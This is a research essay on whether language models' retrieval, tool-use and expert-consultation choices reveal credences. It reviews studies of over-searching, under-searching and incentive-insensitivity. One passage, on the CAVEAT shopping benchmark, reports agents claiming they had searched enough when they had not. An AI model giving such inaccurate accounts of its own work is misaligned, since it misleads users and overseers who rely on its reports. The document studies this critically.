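Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared these systems and others, testing eight published retrieval methods and 27 general-purpose uncertainty scores developed to detect unreliable answers. All 35 used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, with the same keyword search engine and the same copy of Wikipedia. The test used 500 questions from each of six datasets. Three datasets have questions that need one fact (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD), and three have questions that need several (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue).

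For the general-purpose scores, the system first answered without retrieval and computed the score. A classifier fitted on training questions then determined from the score whether to retrieve and answer again. One of the simplest scores was maximum entropy, the highest entropy of any token in the answer. The table gives its results. Accuracy is the share of responses that contain the correct answer, and AUROC measures how well the score separates questions the model gets right without retrieval from those it gets wrong.

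| Dataset | Accuracy, never retrieving | Accuracy, always retrieving | Accuracy with trigger | Retrievals per question with trigger | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.636 | 0.610 | 0.650 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Natural Questions | 0.446 | 0.496 | 0.506 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| SQuAD | 0.176 | 0.312 | 0.312 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | 0.286 | 0.410 | 0.414 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.318 | 0.374 | 0.376 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
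| MuSiQue | 0.106 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The strongest evidence for the trigger comes from TriviaQA, where it scored higher than always retrieving with about a fifth of the retrievals. But it beat never retrieving by only 0.014, and the standard deviation of each accuracy figure is about 0.02. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also fitted several classifiers to each score and reported the best, which probably inflates the result slightly. So the trigger may not have improved on the model's unaided answers at all. The evidence that always retrieving does harm is somewhat stronger, because it also reduced the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one, from 0.592 to 0.522. However, that measure penalises harmless differences in wording.

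On HotpotQA, the trigger saved almost no retrievals, even though the model's uncertainty score was moderately informative, with an AUROC of 0.69, nearly the same as on TriviaQA. The two datasets differed in how much searching helped. Llama answered only 29% of HotpotQA questions correctly on its own, and documents raised this to 41%. When a model is usually wrong and retrieval usually helps, even its more confident answers may be worth checking, especially since the comparison did not penalize retrievals.

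### Good answers from poor triggers

Several published methods answered well even though their uncertainty scores were nearly useless for telling what the model knew. DRAGIN had the highest accuracy of any published method on TriviaQA (0.666) and 2WikiMultihopQA (0.456), but its AUROCs on them were 0.52 and 0.46. On TriviaQA, it in effect classified every question as one the model couldn't answer, although the model could answer 64% of them. Rowen's three versions had AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.51 across the six datasets. The test may be a little unfair to DRAGIN, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues needed a single number for each question and DRAGIN scores individual tokens within a chain of reasoning.

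These systems did well for reasons other than detecting ignorance. DRAGIN retrieved two or three times per question, with queries tailored to each point in the text. The highest accuracy on HotpotQA, 0.438, came from IRCoT, which searches after each reasoning step until it reaches an answer and uses no uncertainty score. So if an adaptive system is more accurate than its rivals, that is little evidence that its trigger detects ignorance.

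SeaKR, by contrast, retrieved on every question, although its score separated known from unknown questions better than any other on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.78. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had tried other thresholds but kept the one from the original experiments, which used an older Llama model. SeaKR's searches therefore gave no evidence of which questions the model could answer, even though its score did. On the harder questions in 2WikiMultihopQA, the score's AUROC was 0.37, meaning that the model tended to look more certain when it was wrong.

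Moskvoretskii and colleagues also fitted the general-purpose triggers on one dataset and tested them on another. The accuracy of the final answers usually fell by less than 4%, but the triggers often became worse at identifying what the model knew, and they tended to retrieve more. If a score of, say, 0.3 meant the same chance of being right on every dataset, a classifier that learned this on one dataset could apply it to another. These scores can rank questions within a dataset, but we can't read them as credences without recalibrating them for each kind of question.

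Estimating uncertainty also takes computation. In *To Retrieve or Not to Retrieve?* (2025), Dhole used disagreement among a GPT-3 model's sampled answers to trigger searches. On 25 questions, the best trigger scored higher than always retrieving. On a larger set of 75, always retrieving scored higher, averaging 0.581 out of 1 with 4.6 searches per question, while the best trigger averaged 0.561 with 2.2. Dhole acknowledges that when searches use few resources, it may be better to search every time than to generate several answers to decide whether to search.

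### What has followed

The earlier methods still serve as baselines. *IntrAgent* (2026), which presents a system for extracting information from scientific papers, uses DRAGIN as its baseline for adaptive retrieval. Other designs no longer trigger retrieval while the model is writing. *Evolve* (2026) describes a system for small models that retrieves everything before the model starts its answer and keeps what it gathered for later sessions.

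Researchers have also shifted their attention from single answers to agents, which plan, search and use other tools over many steps. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 120 papers in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* and found almost no work on agents from before 2024, followed by rapid growth. They show that accurate confidence at each step doesn't guarantee accurate confidence in the outcome. For example, an agent that is right 80% of the time on each of two steps gets both right 64% of the time if its errors are independent, but 80% of the time if the steps always fail together. They also tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

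They argue that a system needs to determine whether intervening now would change the outcome, and that the probability of failure alone is not enough to tell. The HotpotQA results are a small-scale example, since the difference between HotpotQA and TriviaQA was how much retrieval improved the answers.

### Who makes the decision

In all of these systems, an engineer chooses what to measure and where to set the threshold, and a program applies the rule. A teacher who hands a dictionary to any pupil who hesitates over a word is following a similar rule. The hesitation may be a good sign that the pupil doesn't know the word, but she hasn't asked for the dictionary, and she might not have asked if given the choice.

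If an engineer sets FLARE's threshold θ to 0, the system never searches, and if she sets it to 1, it searches at every sentence. The model and its credences, if it has any, are the same in both cases, so how often the system searches mainly reflects θ. The sentences that trigger a search at a given θ are evidence about the model's token probabilities, but anyone with access to the program could read those directly.

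The experiments support a precondition of premise 2, that some confidence score separates what the model knows from what it doesn't. For Llama 3.1 8B the separation was modest, with AUROCs mostly between 0.6 and 0.75 for the better general-purpose scores. Premise 1 fails because the model can't choose to search. Premise 4 requires the model's confidence to cause the choice. The score does cause the search, but only because a programmer wrote code that connects them, so the connection isn't evidence of how the model works.

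A score can be useful even if the model has no access to it. SeaKR's score comes from comparing 20 separate continuations, and a model producing one continuation has no access to the other 19. Maximum entropy comes from a single answer, so the information it summarises is present while the model runs. Experiments on models' internal states are needed to test whether they use such information when they can call a tool themselves.

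Jiang and colleagues compared FLARE's threshold with a variant in which the model saw examples of search requests and wrote its own. The variant scored 42.4% on the two-fact questions, against 51.0% for the version with a threshold. The two versions also used different queries, and Jiang and colleagues suspected that the model's own were unreliable, so the gap doesn't show that the model was worse at knowing when to search. When Dhole ran the variant on 25 questions, it made 4.8 searches per question, about as many as a system that always retrieved. Both experiments used GPT-3-era models that had learned to search from a few examples in a prompt, so the results are weak evidence about later models trained to search for themselves.

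Someone studying a finished product from outside can't always tell why an assistant searched before answering. The model may have chosen to search, its token probabilities may have crossed a threshold, or a rule about obscure names may have triggered the search. The argument from information seeking to credence applies only when the model chose to search.

### A credence held by the whole system

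One might object that this draws the boundary in the wrong place. The model and the trigger together form a system that searches more often when its confidence score is low, and the score causes the search. We don't require the part of a person's brain that registers doubt to be the part that moves her hand to the phone book. On this view, the system can have a credence even though one component is a neural network and the other is a few lines of code.

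The objection has some force on the behaviourist reading of credence, which requires only consistent choices. But FLARE's choices make sense only within narrow limits, because its threshold stays where the engineer set it, however many points a search deducts and however serious an error is. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses none, and the source is right 90% of the time, the threshold should be 0.85 when a search deducts 0.05 points and 0.50 when it deducts 0.40. A fixed threshold fits at most one of these cases. An engineer could make the system's choices sensible by adjusting the threshold for each deduction, but then the engineer would be weighing the deduction, not the system.

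A system like the one Dong and colleagues built for questioning users is a better candidate. A program uses the model's stated probabilities to calculate whether a question is worth the burden of asking it. The system responds to changes in that burden and in the stakes without anyone adjusting it, so a behaviourist would have good reason to attribute credences to it.

This would still not establish anything about the model on its own. The same model could be connected to two triggers, one using entropy and the other using page views. If a user asked about an obscure film whose director the model remembers, the page-view system would search and the entropy system might not. The behaviourist would then have to say that only the page-view system doubts the answer, though both systems contain the same model in the same state.

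A credence should also explain more than one kind of behavior. If FLARE searches because a token had a probability of 0.3, and the user then asks the model how sure it was before the search, it may well answer "95%", because the program that triggers the search doesn't pass that score to the model. The case that a system has a credence would be stronger if its searches and its statements about how sure it was came from the same estimate.

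## Over-searching and under-searching

In some newer systems, the language model decides when to search. Search-R1, an open agent from 2025, writes out its reasoning and can insert a query at any point. A program runs the query and adds the results to the text, and the model continues until it writes an answer. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning. The model attempted many questions, and the training made whatever it did in its successful attempts more likely. The developers did not set a threshold of uncertainty at which it should search.

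An agent like this can over-search by looking for information that can't improve its answer enough to justify the search, which makes its searches weaker evidence of doubt. It can also under-search by answering without information that would have justified a search, which makes not searching weaker evidence of confidence.

### Counting the failures

Most researchers use a simpler test than weighing a search's benefits against its drawbacks. They check whether the model could have answered correctly without searching. *SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to whole questions. It defines the tool overuse rate as the share of all questions that a model answers correctly without tools but uses a tool on anyway. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the rate for Llama 3.1 8B was over 50%.

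This rate partly depends on how many problems a model can solve alone. A model that can solve only 10% of the problems alone, and always uses a tool, has a rate of 10%. A model that can solve 90% alone, and uses a tool on a fifth of those, has a rate of 18%, even though it uses tools far less often. β alone is a better measure of the tendency to use tools unnecessarily. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports it as the question-level over-search ratio, which was 82.8% for a 7-billion-parameter Search-R1.

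Neither measure detects under-searching. In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) account for both errors by treating each decision whether to search as a classification, with "search not needed" as the positive class. Precision is the share of unsearched questions that the model could answer alone, and recall is the share of questions it could answer alone for which it did not search. Their score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. They tested a Search-R1 trained from a different version of the same base model. It searched on every question, though it could have answered 27.6% of them alone, so its recall and F1 were both 0.

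F1 is a lopsided measure, however, because a model that never searches automatically gets a recall of 1. In Lin and colleagues' table, such a model answered 27.6% of the questions correctly, which gives it a precision of 0.276 and an F1 of about 0.43. Search-R1 had a lower F1 but answered 39.4% correctly.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, define over-searching for a whole dataset instead. It occurs when further searches keep adding to the cost but barely increase the number of correct responses. They track this with Tokens Per Correctness:

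(generated tokens + 0.25 × input tokens + 500 × searches) ÷ correct responses

The weights reflect typical market prices. This measure can be calculated without deciding whether any particular search was necessary, but it can rise even when searching is worthwhile. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly without search, using 200 tokens per question, or 400 per correct response. With search, it answers 90 correctly using 900 tokens per question, or 1,000 per correct response. Each of the 40 additional correct answers took 1,750 extra tokens, which might be worthwhile for a doctor but not for someone settling a bet. Xie and colleagues accept that when searching becomes excessive depends on the application.

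### Need depends on the model

Wang and colleagues proposed in 2026 that an agent should use external tools only when they are "epistemically necessary". *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) explains that a tool is necessary in this sense when the agent can't resolve its uncertainty through internal reasoning alone. The criterion leaves out the resources a search takes and the seriousness of an error, both of which affect the value of information. But it correctly treats the need for a tool as depending on the model as well as the question, since one model may remember what another has to look up.

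A fixed label ignores this difference. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about familiar facts and 200 about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which they believed was after the models' training data ended. They counted a search as necessary for every news question and unnecessary for every familiar one. The label suits the familiar questions, because each of the five models tested answered at least 98.5% of them correctly without searching. It suits the news questions less well, because GPT-5 mini answered 37% of them correctly without tools, no doubt partly by guessing well among the four options.

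Training can also change which questions a model needs to search for. As Tang and colleagues trained an agent, the share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Labels made at the start to mark which questions needed a search would have gone out of date before training ended.

For these reasons, researchers increasingly judge need by the model's own unaided accuracy. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) partly follows this approach, sorting tasks into three levels of difficulty and checking the levels by having models attempt every task without tools. A single model can make both errors when measured against its own abilities. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B overused tools on arithmetic and underused them on a set of questions that invite common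 misconceptions.

### Judging each search with hindsight

An agent answering a question in several steps may need to search at some steps but not others. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Search Wisely*, examined individual steps taken by Search-R1 and a similar agent, R1-Searcher, on four sets of questions that require several facts. For each step with a search, they cut off the text just before the query and had the agent answer from memory. Another model judged whether this answer was equivalent to the one the agent gave after searching. The answers were equivalent in 20.2% of R1-Searcher's search steps and 27.7% of Search-R1's.

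For steps without a search, Wu and colleagues compared the agent's answer with one from a stronger model, such as GPT-4o. The answers disagreed in 63% of these steps for R1-Searcher and 34% for Search-R1. When R1-Searcher answered a question without searching at all, they disagreed over 72% of the time.

Wu and colleagues describe the over-searched steps as ones the agents could have answered correctly from memory, but their procedure checks only whether an agent gives the same answer before and after a search, so a repeated wrong answer would also count as over-searching. Their under-search rate counts every wrong answer given without a search, including reasoning mistakes that no document would have corrected. The rate also depends on the stronger model being right.

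A more basic difficulty is that hindsight makes sensible searches look wasteful. Suppose a well-calibrated agent is 60% confident in its answer and can consult a source that is right 90% of the time, with 0.1 points deducted for doing so. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses nothing, the agent should consult the source, because it can expect 0.8 points from consulting and 0.6 from answering alone. But on 60% of such questions its own answer would have been right, and a researcher would record over-searching. By this standard, even an ideal agent over-searches when it checks answers it is unsure of.

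An over-search rate of 27.7% is therefore compatible with good judgement. A calibrated agent that searched only when its credence was near 0.28 would have about the same rate. To show that searches were wasteful when the agent made them, a researcher would have to show that the agent had some sign beforehand that it would be right on those steps.

The under-search rates are harder to justify. A calibrated agent that skipped searches only at a credence of 0.9 would be wrong on about 10% of the steps it left unsearched. Even if half of R1-Searcher's recorded errors came from faulty reasoning or bad reference answers, the remaining errors would still make up more than 30% of its unsearched steps.

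### Accuracy is not credence

Poorly chosen searches don't show that a model's credences are poor. Suppose a model would answer 95 of 100 questions correctly from memory but searches on all of them. It may underestimate its accuracy, with credences around 0.5. It may have credences around 0.95 but a habit of searching before it answers anything factual. Or it may have credences around 0.95 and search because searching carries no penalty and the source is right 99% of the time, which would not be a mistake. Its unaided accuracy and its searches are the same in all three cases.

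Increasing the points deducted for each search would help show whether a model over-searches from habit or because it underrates itself. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nothing, and the source is right 99% of the time. A model with a credence of 0.5 should then search whenever the deduction is below 0.49 points, and one with a credence of 0.95 only when it is below 0.04. A model searching purely from habit might keep searching however large the deduction. A separate confidence score would also help, since a low score would support the explanation that the model underrates itself.

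Under-searching is just as ambiguous. A model that answers without searching and is usually wrong may be overconfident. It may also doubt its answer but fail to act on the doubt, or think that the search engine won't help.

Low confidence can't fully explain some unnecessary tool calls. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports tests in which every available tool was irrelevant to the user's request. Top-tier models still called one 19.8% of the time on average, and the error rate for open-source models rose to 37.5%. An irrelevant tool can't help even a model that has no idea of the answer, so a model that calls one has either misjudged the tool or acted from habit.

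Qian and colleagues found something similar in two agent systems built on OpenAI's GPT models. They gave each system 50 maths problems that it could solve without tools and told it to use tools only when necessary. XAgent used its file system 35 times, in some cases to save results it had already saved. AgentGPT called its code-writing tool 16 times, sometimes after it had produced the answer. Saving a file isn't information seeking, so counting all tool calls can greatly overstate the agent's doubt.

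### Questions with no answer

Search is also wasted on questions that no document can answer. Xie and colleagues built a set of 1,188 questions, half answerable and half not, and matched the two halves in length and subject. Some of the unanswerable questions are about things nobody knows, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others have a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or lack a necessary detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state). The right response to these is to abstain, which includes pointing out the false premise or asking what the user meant.

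Nine models answered the questions with and without a Wikipedia search tool, and another model graded the responses. The table gives the published averages.

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions answered correctly | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Unanswerable questions on which the model abstained | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Tokens Per Correctness | 382 | 765 |

Xie and colleagues report a 24.0% gain and a 12.8% loss in accuracy. These are relative changes, equivalent to 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points.

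Search reduced correct abstention in most of these models, but usually not by much. Much of the loss comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, and one of them, Kimi-K2, abstained slightly more often with search. The nine models' individual figures average 53.6% without search, a little below the published average of 54.7%.

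The loss is consistent with Good's theorem that free evidence never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. Averaged over both halves of the set, correct responses rose from about 55% to 58%, and a rational agent might accept more errors on one kind of question to get more right answers on another. Still, the models seem to have given misleading documents too much weight. When the retrieved documents relevant to an unanswerable question all appeared to support an answer, six of the models abstained only 16% to 20% of the time. When they all indicated that the question had no answer, the models abstained 89% to 99% of the time. Documents of the second kind made up only 13% to 22% of what the searches returned. People seldom write pages about what nobody knows, and a careful reader would allow for this scarcity when weighing the results.

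Searching on an unanswerable question can be reasonable given what the model knows at the time. A model asked who won the 2030 World Cup may not know today's date, and so whether the tournament has happened, so it is reasonable to run a quick search. But if a user asks for the capital of Georgia, searching won't help, because only the user knows whether they mean the country or the US state.

### More searches and more reasoning

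Xie and colleagues varied how many searches o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, could make. Overall accuracy here is the average of its accuracy on answerable questions and its abstention rate on unanswerable ones.

| Maximum searches | Overall accuracy | Tokens Per Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.9% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.9% | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.7% | 6,510 |
| 19 | 60.1% | 9,120 |

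Allowing more than three searches nearly doubled the cost of each correct response without improving overall accuracy or correct abstention. Overall accuracy fell slightly after three searches, but this could easily be chance, because one percentage point is only about 12 questions. Correct abstention fell from 52.3% with no searches to 46.3% when up to 19 were allowed.

The effect of reasoning is less clear. When Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, Tokens Per Correctness nearly tripled, from 517 to 1,492. Correct answers rose from 74.1% to 74.6%, and abstention fell from 46.6% to 45.4%. They conclude that more reasoning makes abstention worse, but abstention fell by only about seven questions out of 594, and correct answers rose by about three. This is good evidence that the extra reasoning was wasted, but the evidence that it did harm is weak.

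Poor results seem to encourage more searching. When Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages, the cost per correct response rose 3.6-fold. An agent that noticed how little the collection contained should have valued another search less, so the additional searches are poor evidence that the agent expected to learn anything.

Changing the prompt helped more than changing the documents. Xie and colleagues told six models that abstaining was acceptable, showed them examples of abstention, and had them first assess whether the question had an answer. Average abstention rose from 50.2% to between 60.2% and 63.4%, while correct answers fell only from 71.4% to about 70%. If the prompts had just made the models more reluctant to answer anything, correct answers should have fallen much further. The models evidently had some ability to recognise unanswerable questions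 but didn't use it by default, so part of their failure to abstain came from their policy on when to answer rather than from a lack of knowledge.

### How training creates the habit

Suppose a model would answer a question correctly with probability p on its own and q after searching. If training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no penalty for searching, the model does best by searching whenever q is greater than p. Skipping the search on a question it can already answer doesn't increase the reward. Always searching therefore gets nearly the highest possible reward, unless searching often makes the model less likely to answer correctly.

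Tang and colleagues saw this policy develop in an agent they trained with a reward for correct answers alone. By step 50, the agent had almost stopped attempting questions without searching. The share of its searches that came after it had already found enough evidence kept rising, to about half. A search by such an agent is almost no evidence of doubt, even if the agent has accurate credences, because its training gave it no reason to act on them.

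The obvious remedy for over-searching is to penalize each search. Lin and colleagues tested a reward of 1 − 0.05n for a correct answer after n searches, and 0 for a wrong answer. In theory this penalty is mild. If a model has probability p of answering correctly without searching and q after one search, searching once raises its expected reward whenever 0.95q is greater than p. When q is 0.6, the model should still search at any p below 0.57. But a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained this way searched too little. It answered 33.2% of questions correctly, compared with 38.1% for Search-R1 built on the same model, and it could answer only 36% of the questions for which it didn't search. When Tang and colleagues applied a fixed penalty, the agent's searches fell sharply and its training collapsed around step 250.

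The training algorithm may explain part of this. Both teams used GRPO, which has the model attempt each question several times and, in its standard form, scores each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Suppose all five attempts at a question are correct, but four of them search and receive a reward of 0.95 instead of 1. The attempt without a search scores +2, and the others score −0.5. The scores would be the same if one attempt were correct, four were wrong, and there were no penalties. So on easy questions, a 0.05 penalty can affect training as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer, and the resulting habit of not searching may carry over to hard questions.

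### Training a model to predict its own success

Lin and colleagues' own method, AdaSearch, separates answering a question from deciding whether to search. They first train a model to answer questions both with and without search. The model then answers each training question several times from memory, and they label the question "yes" if at least half the answers are right and "no" otherwise. Finally, they train the model to reason about the question and predict its label. In use, the model predicts the label first and searches only if the prediction is "no".

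With Qwen2.5 3B, AdaSearch answered 36.0% of questions correctly, slightly fewer than Search-R1, and its F1 was 54.0%, compared with 0.1% for Search-R1. Across the two 3-billion-parameter models tested, it made roughly a third fewer searches. Its decisions about when to search are a better basis for inferring credences than constant searching, because they are trained predictions of the model's accuracy without search. But on average across the test sets, the Qwen model could answer only 45% of the questions it chose not to search for. If its choices reflect credences, those credences were often too high.

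The engineers also chose the threshold of one half. When Lin and colleagues raised it, the model searched more. As with FLARE, how often the model searches partly reflects a number that someone else chose, although here the training builds that number into the model's weights. This training doesn't teach the model to search less when searches become expensive, so it might make the same choices at any price.

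Tang and colleagues' method, SAAS, tracks what the model knows as it learns. During training, the agent attempts each question several times with search and several times without. If at least two attempts without search succeed, SAAS penalises every search on that question. If only attempts with search succeed, it penalises searches beyond the fewest that any successful attempt needed. It applies these penalties only to fully correct answers, and only after a first stage that rewards accuracy alone. Skipping the first stage reduced a 3-billion-parameter agent's average accuracy from 45.8% to 40.9%. Classifying each question once before training, instead of updating the classifications during training, reduced accuracy to 42.8%.

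With a 7-billion-parameter model, SAAS searched about once per question. HiPRAG, the most accurate rival, searched more than twice per question and was about one point more accurate. SAAS still searched on 45.9% of the questions it could have answered without searching. Some of these searches may be sensible checks of half-known facts, but a search by this agent is only moderate evidence that it would have been wrong without one.

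In SMART, Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o break questions into steps, label each step as needing a tool or not, and justify each label. They then trained Llama and Mistral models on the results. The trained models used tools 24% less and performed over 37% better. Qian and colleagues define overuse relative to each model, but their training labels are the same for all models. In their illustration, Tim Cook's connection with Apple is a slow-changing fact to recall from memory, and Apple's newest chip is a fast-changing one to look up. A model can learn to search for fast-changing facts, and to give a fluent reason for doing so, without using any estimate of what it knows.

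### Confidence in a query

Wu and colleagues tried to reduce both kinds of error by rewarding confident searches. They continued training a 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 with a reward of 1 only if the model answered correctly and every token in its search queries had a probability above 0.4. If the model didn't search, it needed only a correct answer. Average accuracy on seven datasets was 34.4%, compared with 30.9% for the same model after further training with the ordinary reward. The over-search rate was 19.9% compared with 21.1%, and the under-search rate was 34.7% compared with 42.0%.

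Wu and colleagues had some reason to expect an improvement. In an earlier test of four agents on four datasets, responses whose queries had higher token probabilities were more accurate in 10 of 16 comparisons and equally accurate in the other six. They treat these probabilities as a sign of how well an agent knows the limits of its own knowledge.

But the probability of a query's tokens measures how predictable the wording is, not how confident the model is in the answer. One of Wu and colleagues' examples asks which country the football club Sul América is in. The trained model's query repeats the question almost word for word and has a confidence of 0.99 because the wording was easy to predict. The model's credence that the club is Brazilian could have been 0.95 or 0.1. The score also falls when a query could be worded in several ways, as it does in FLARE. Wu and colleagues include the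 marker that opens the query, and its probability reflects the model's inclination to search. But the score is the lowest probability of any token, so it will often come from an awkward word instead. The method may therefore work by teaching the model to write simpler queries, without changing how well it judges what it knows.

### Commercial models

Some commercial models search much more selectively than Search-R1. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's test, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and on only 2 of the 200 familiar ones. The questions' wording explains part of this, because 58% of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent", compared with only one familiar question. The two models were less likely to search successfully on news questions without these cues, but they still did so on most of them.

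A model that doesn't search isn't necessarily confident. Mistral Small searched on only 39 of 191 news questions, and got 38 of those right. On 90 of the 152 questions where it didn't search, it chose the option "Not enough information to answer". It apparently registered that it lacked the information and still didn't use a reliable tool.

The experiment had faults that might account for some of this. The prompt told Mistral Small to search only for current information or for obscure facts that it didn't know, but because of a programming error, GPT-5 mini never received this instruction. A second call converted Mistral Small's free-text response into a choice without access to the question or the options, which may have produced some of the abstentions. But in the run without tools, where a single call produced the answer, Mistral Small still abstained on about 43% of the news questions,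 so it probably recognised many of the gaps in its knowledge.

More capable models under-search too. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests shopping agents in simulated stores that steer customers towards particular products. On its hardest tasks, the best product was deep in 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, stopped on the first page in all 50 of its failed runs and bought something that met the user's requirements but wasn't the best choice. These are only the failures, so they don't show how often the model stops too soon. In a wider review of 200 runs, agents often said they had searched enough in both successful and failed runs, so the statement was a poor guide to whether they had. Stopping on the first page isn't clear evidence of confidence either, because an agent reluctant to open more pages might buy an adequate product while thinking it quite likely that a later page had a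 better one.

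## Paid help: whether asking follows confidence, reliability and price

When an agent searches the web, nobody can say exactly how likely the search was to help, so it is hard to tell a mistaken search from a sensible one. You et al. avoided this problem by offering models an expert with a stated accuracy, for a stated deduction in points, and comparing the models' choices with the rule that maximises expected score. The seven open-weight models they tested asked more often when they were less confident, but the expert's accuracy and the size of the deduction had almost no effect on how often they asked.

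### One question under 54 sets of terms

The main experiment tested models from three developers on 2,291 four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, which covers the sciences, humanities and social sciences. A model gave a digit from 1 to 4 to answer, or 5 to consult an expert. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, whether it came from the model or the expert. Each consultation deducted a fixed fee of 0, 0.1 or 0.2 points and a waiting charge of between 0 and 1.5 points, even if the expert was wrong. The expert was right 60%, 80% or 95% of the time. The fees, waiting charges and accuracy levels made 54 combinations, and every model faced every question under all of them.

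The confidence score was the token probability of the model's preferred option in a separate prompt that didn't mention an expert. You and your colleagues rescaled it with one number per model, fitted on 1,000 other questions. After that, the expected calibration error was only 0.018 to 0.059, so a score of 0.72 meant roughly a 72% chance of being right.

Suppose a model has a score of 0.72 on a question and can ask an expert that is right 95% of the time and charges no fixed fee. Answering alone is worth 0.72 points.

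| Waiting charge | Score if the expert is right | Score if the expert is wrong | Expected score from asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | Ask |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.85 | Ask |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.75 | Ask |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.45 | 0.50 | Answer alone |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.15 | Answer alone |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.55 | Answer alone |

If the model followed the rule, its switch between 0.2 and 0.45 would place its credence between 0.50 and 0.75.

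In the last row, unlike the two above it, asking is a dominated choice. The charge is 1.5, so even a right answer from the expert scores lower than a wrong answer the model gives alone. At a charge of 0.8, asking is a bad bet but can still raise the score, because a right answer from the expert leaves 0.2 points and a wrong answer of the model's own leaves 0.

### Asking follows confidence

You et al. fitted a regression for each model that gave each of the 54 combinations its own baseline rate of asking. When the odds that the model was right doubled, for instance from a score of 0.50 to 0.67, the odds of asking fell by about 30% in the model with the weakest relationship and 61% in the one with the strongest. All seven confidence intervals excluded zero.

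Each combination had its own baseline, so differences in price or expert accuracy can't explain this result. Differences between the questions might explain it, because the regression didn't control for topic, length or wording. The result is strong evidence for premise 2 of the argument from seeking to credence, but it doesn't test premise 3.

### Reliability and price hardly matter

The table compares the changes in how often models ask that the expected-score rule implies with those You and colleagues observed. Each range is in percentage points and covers the seven models.

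| Change in the terms | Implied change in asking | Observed change in asking |
|---|---|---|
| Expert accuracy rises from 60% to 95%, with free help | +42.0 to +72.4 | −4.3 to +5.6 |
| Waiting charge rises from 0 to 0.1 | −15.6 to −10.1 | −0.6 to +14.4 |

Four of the models asked slightly less when the expert became more accurate. A different set of four asked at least 12 points more when a charge first appeared. When the waiting charge rose from zero to 1.5 points, asking increased by 3.7 to 15.1 points in six models and fell by 0.6 points in the seventh.

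At a charge of 0.8, the rule never favours asking in this experiment, because asking is worth at most 0.15 points and a model's credence in the best of four options is at least 0.25. The models still asked on 20.3% to 96.2% of trials.

Models can be just as insensitive to incentives when the alternative to answering is abstaining. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 points to 100, which raises the credence needed to justify answering from 0.09 to 0.99. The models abstained about as rarely as before.

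### Asking for a certain loss

At the highest charge, where asking is dominated by answering alone, the seven models still asked on between 20.8% and 94.1% of trials. This failure is more robust than the others because it doesn't depend on how well the models' confidence was measured, whether a model believed the stated accuracy, or whether each point was worth the same to it. Any model that preferred more points to fewer and applied the scoring rules would answer alone.

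The seven models may be unusually prone to this error. You and colleagues chose only models that asked on 5% to 95% of questions when an expert with 80% accuracy was free, which excluded models that hardly ever ask. They also ran a wider test on 46 models from nine developers, some available only through their developers' services. At the highest charge, 28 of the 46 asked significantly more than 5% of the time, and 16 of those asked significantly more than half the time. The other 18 may have largely avoided the error. Some models were given as few as 100 questions per charge, and response formats varied between models, so the test is better evidence that the error is common than that any particular model makes it.

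A preference for the digit 5 could also have inflated asking in the main experiment, where 5 always meant "consult". On 512 science questions from another test, ARC-Challenge, You and colleagues rotated the labels among the options. At the highest charge, with an expert that was right 80% of the time, Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, asked on 12.3% of these questions, compared with 56.0% in the main experiment. Part of the drop could come from the questions being easier for it. Qwen3-4B still asked on 58.3%. Labels can't explain the asking in a further experiment on trivia questions, where models consulted the expert through a tool call. Gemma-4-E4B made the call 90.3% of the time when it was certain to lose at least half a point.

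### A ranking without a number

Because of these failures, an observer can't infer the model's credences from its choices. If a wrong answer loses nothing, a model that gives up k points for information of any kind should have a credence of at most 1 − k. For a model that gives up 1.5 points, that limit is −0.5, which is impossible because a credence can't be negative. An observer who looked only at choices where the information took fewer points would get a possible credence, but the model would have made those choices by the same faulty process.

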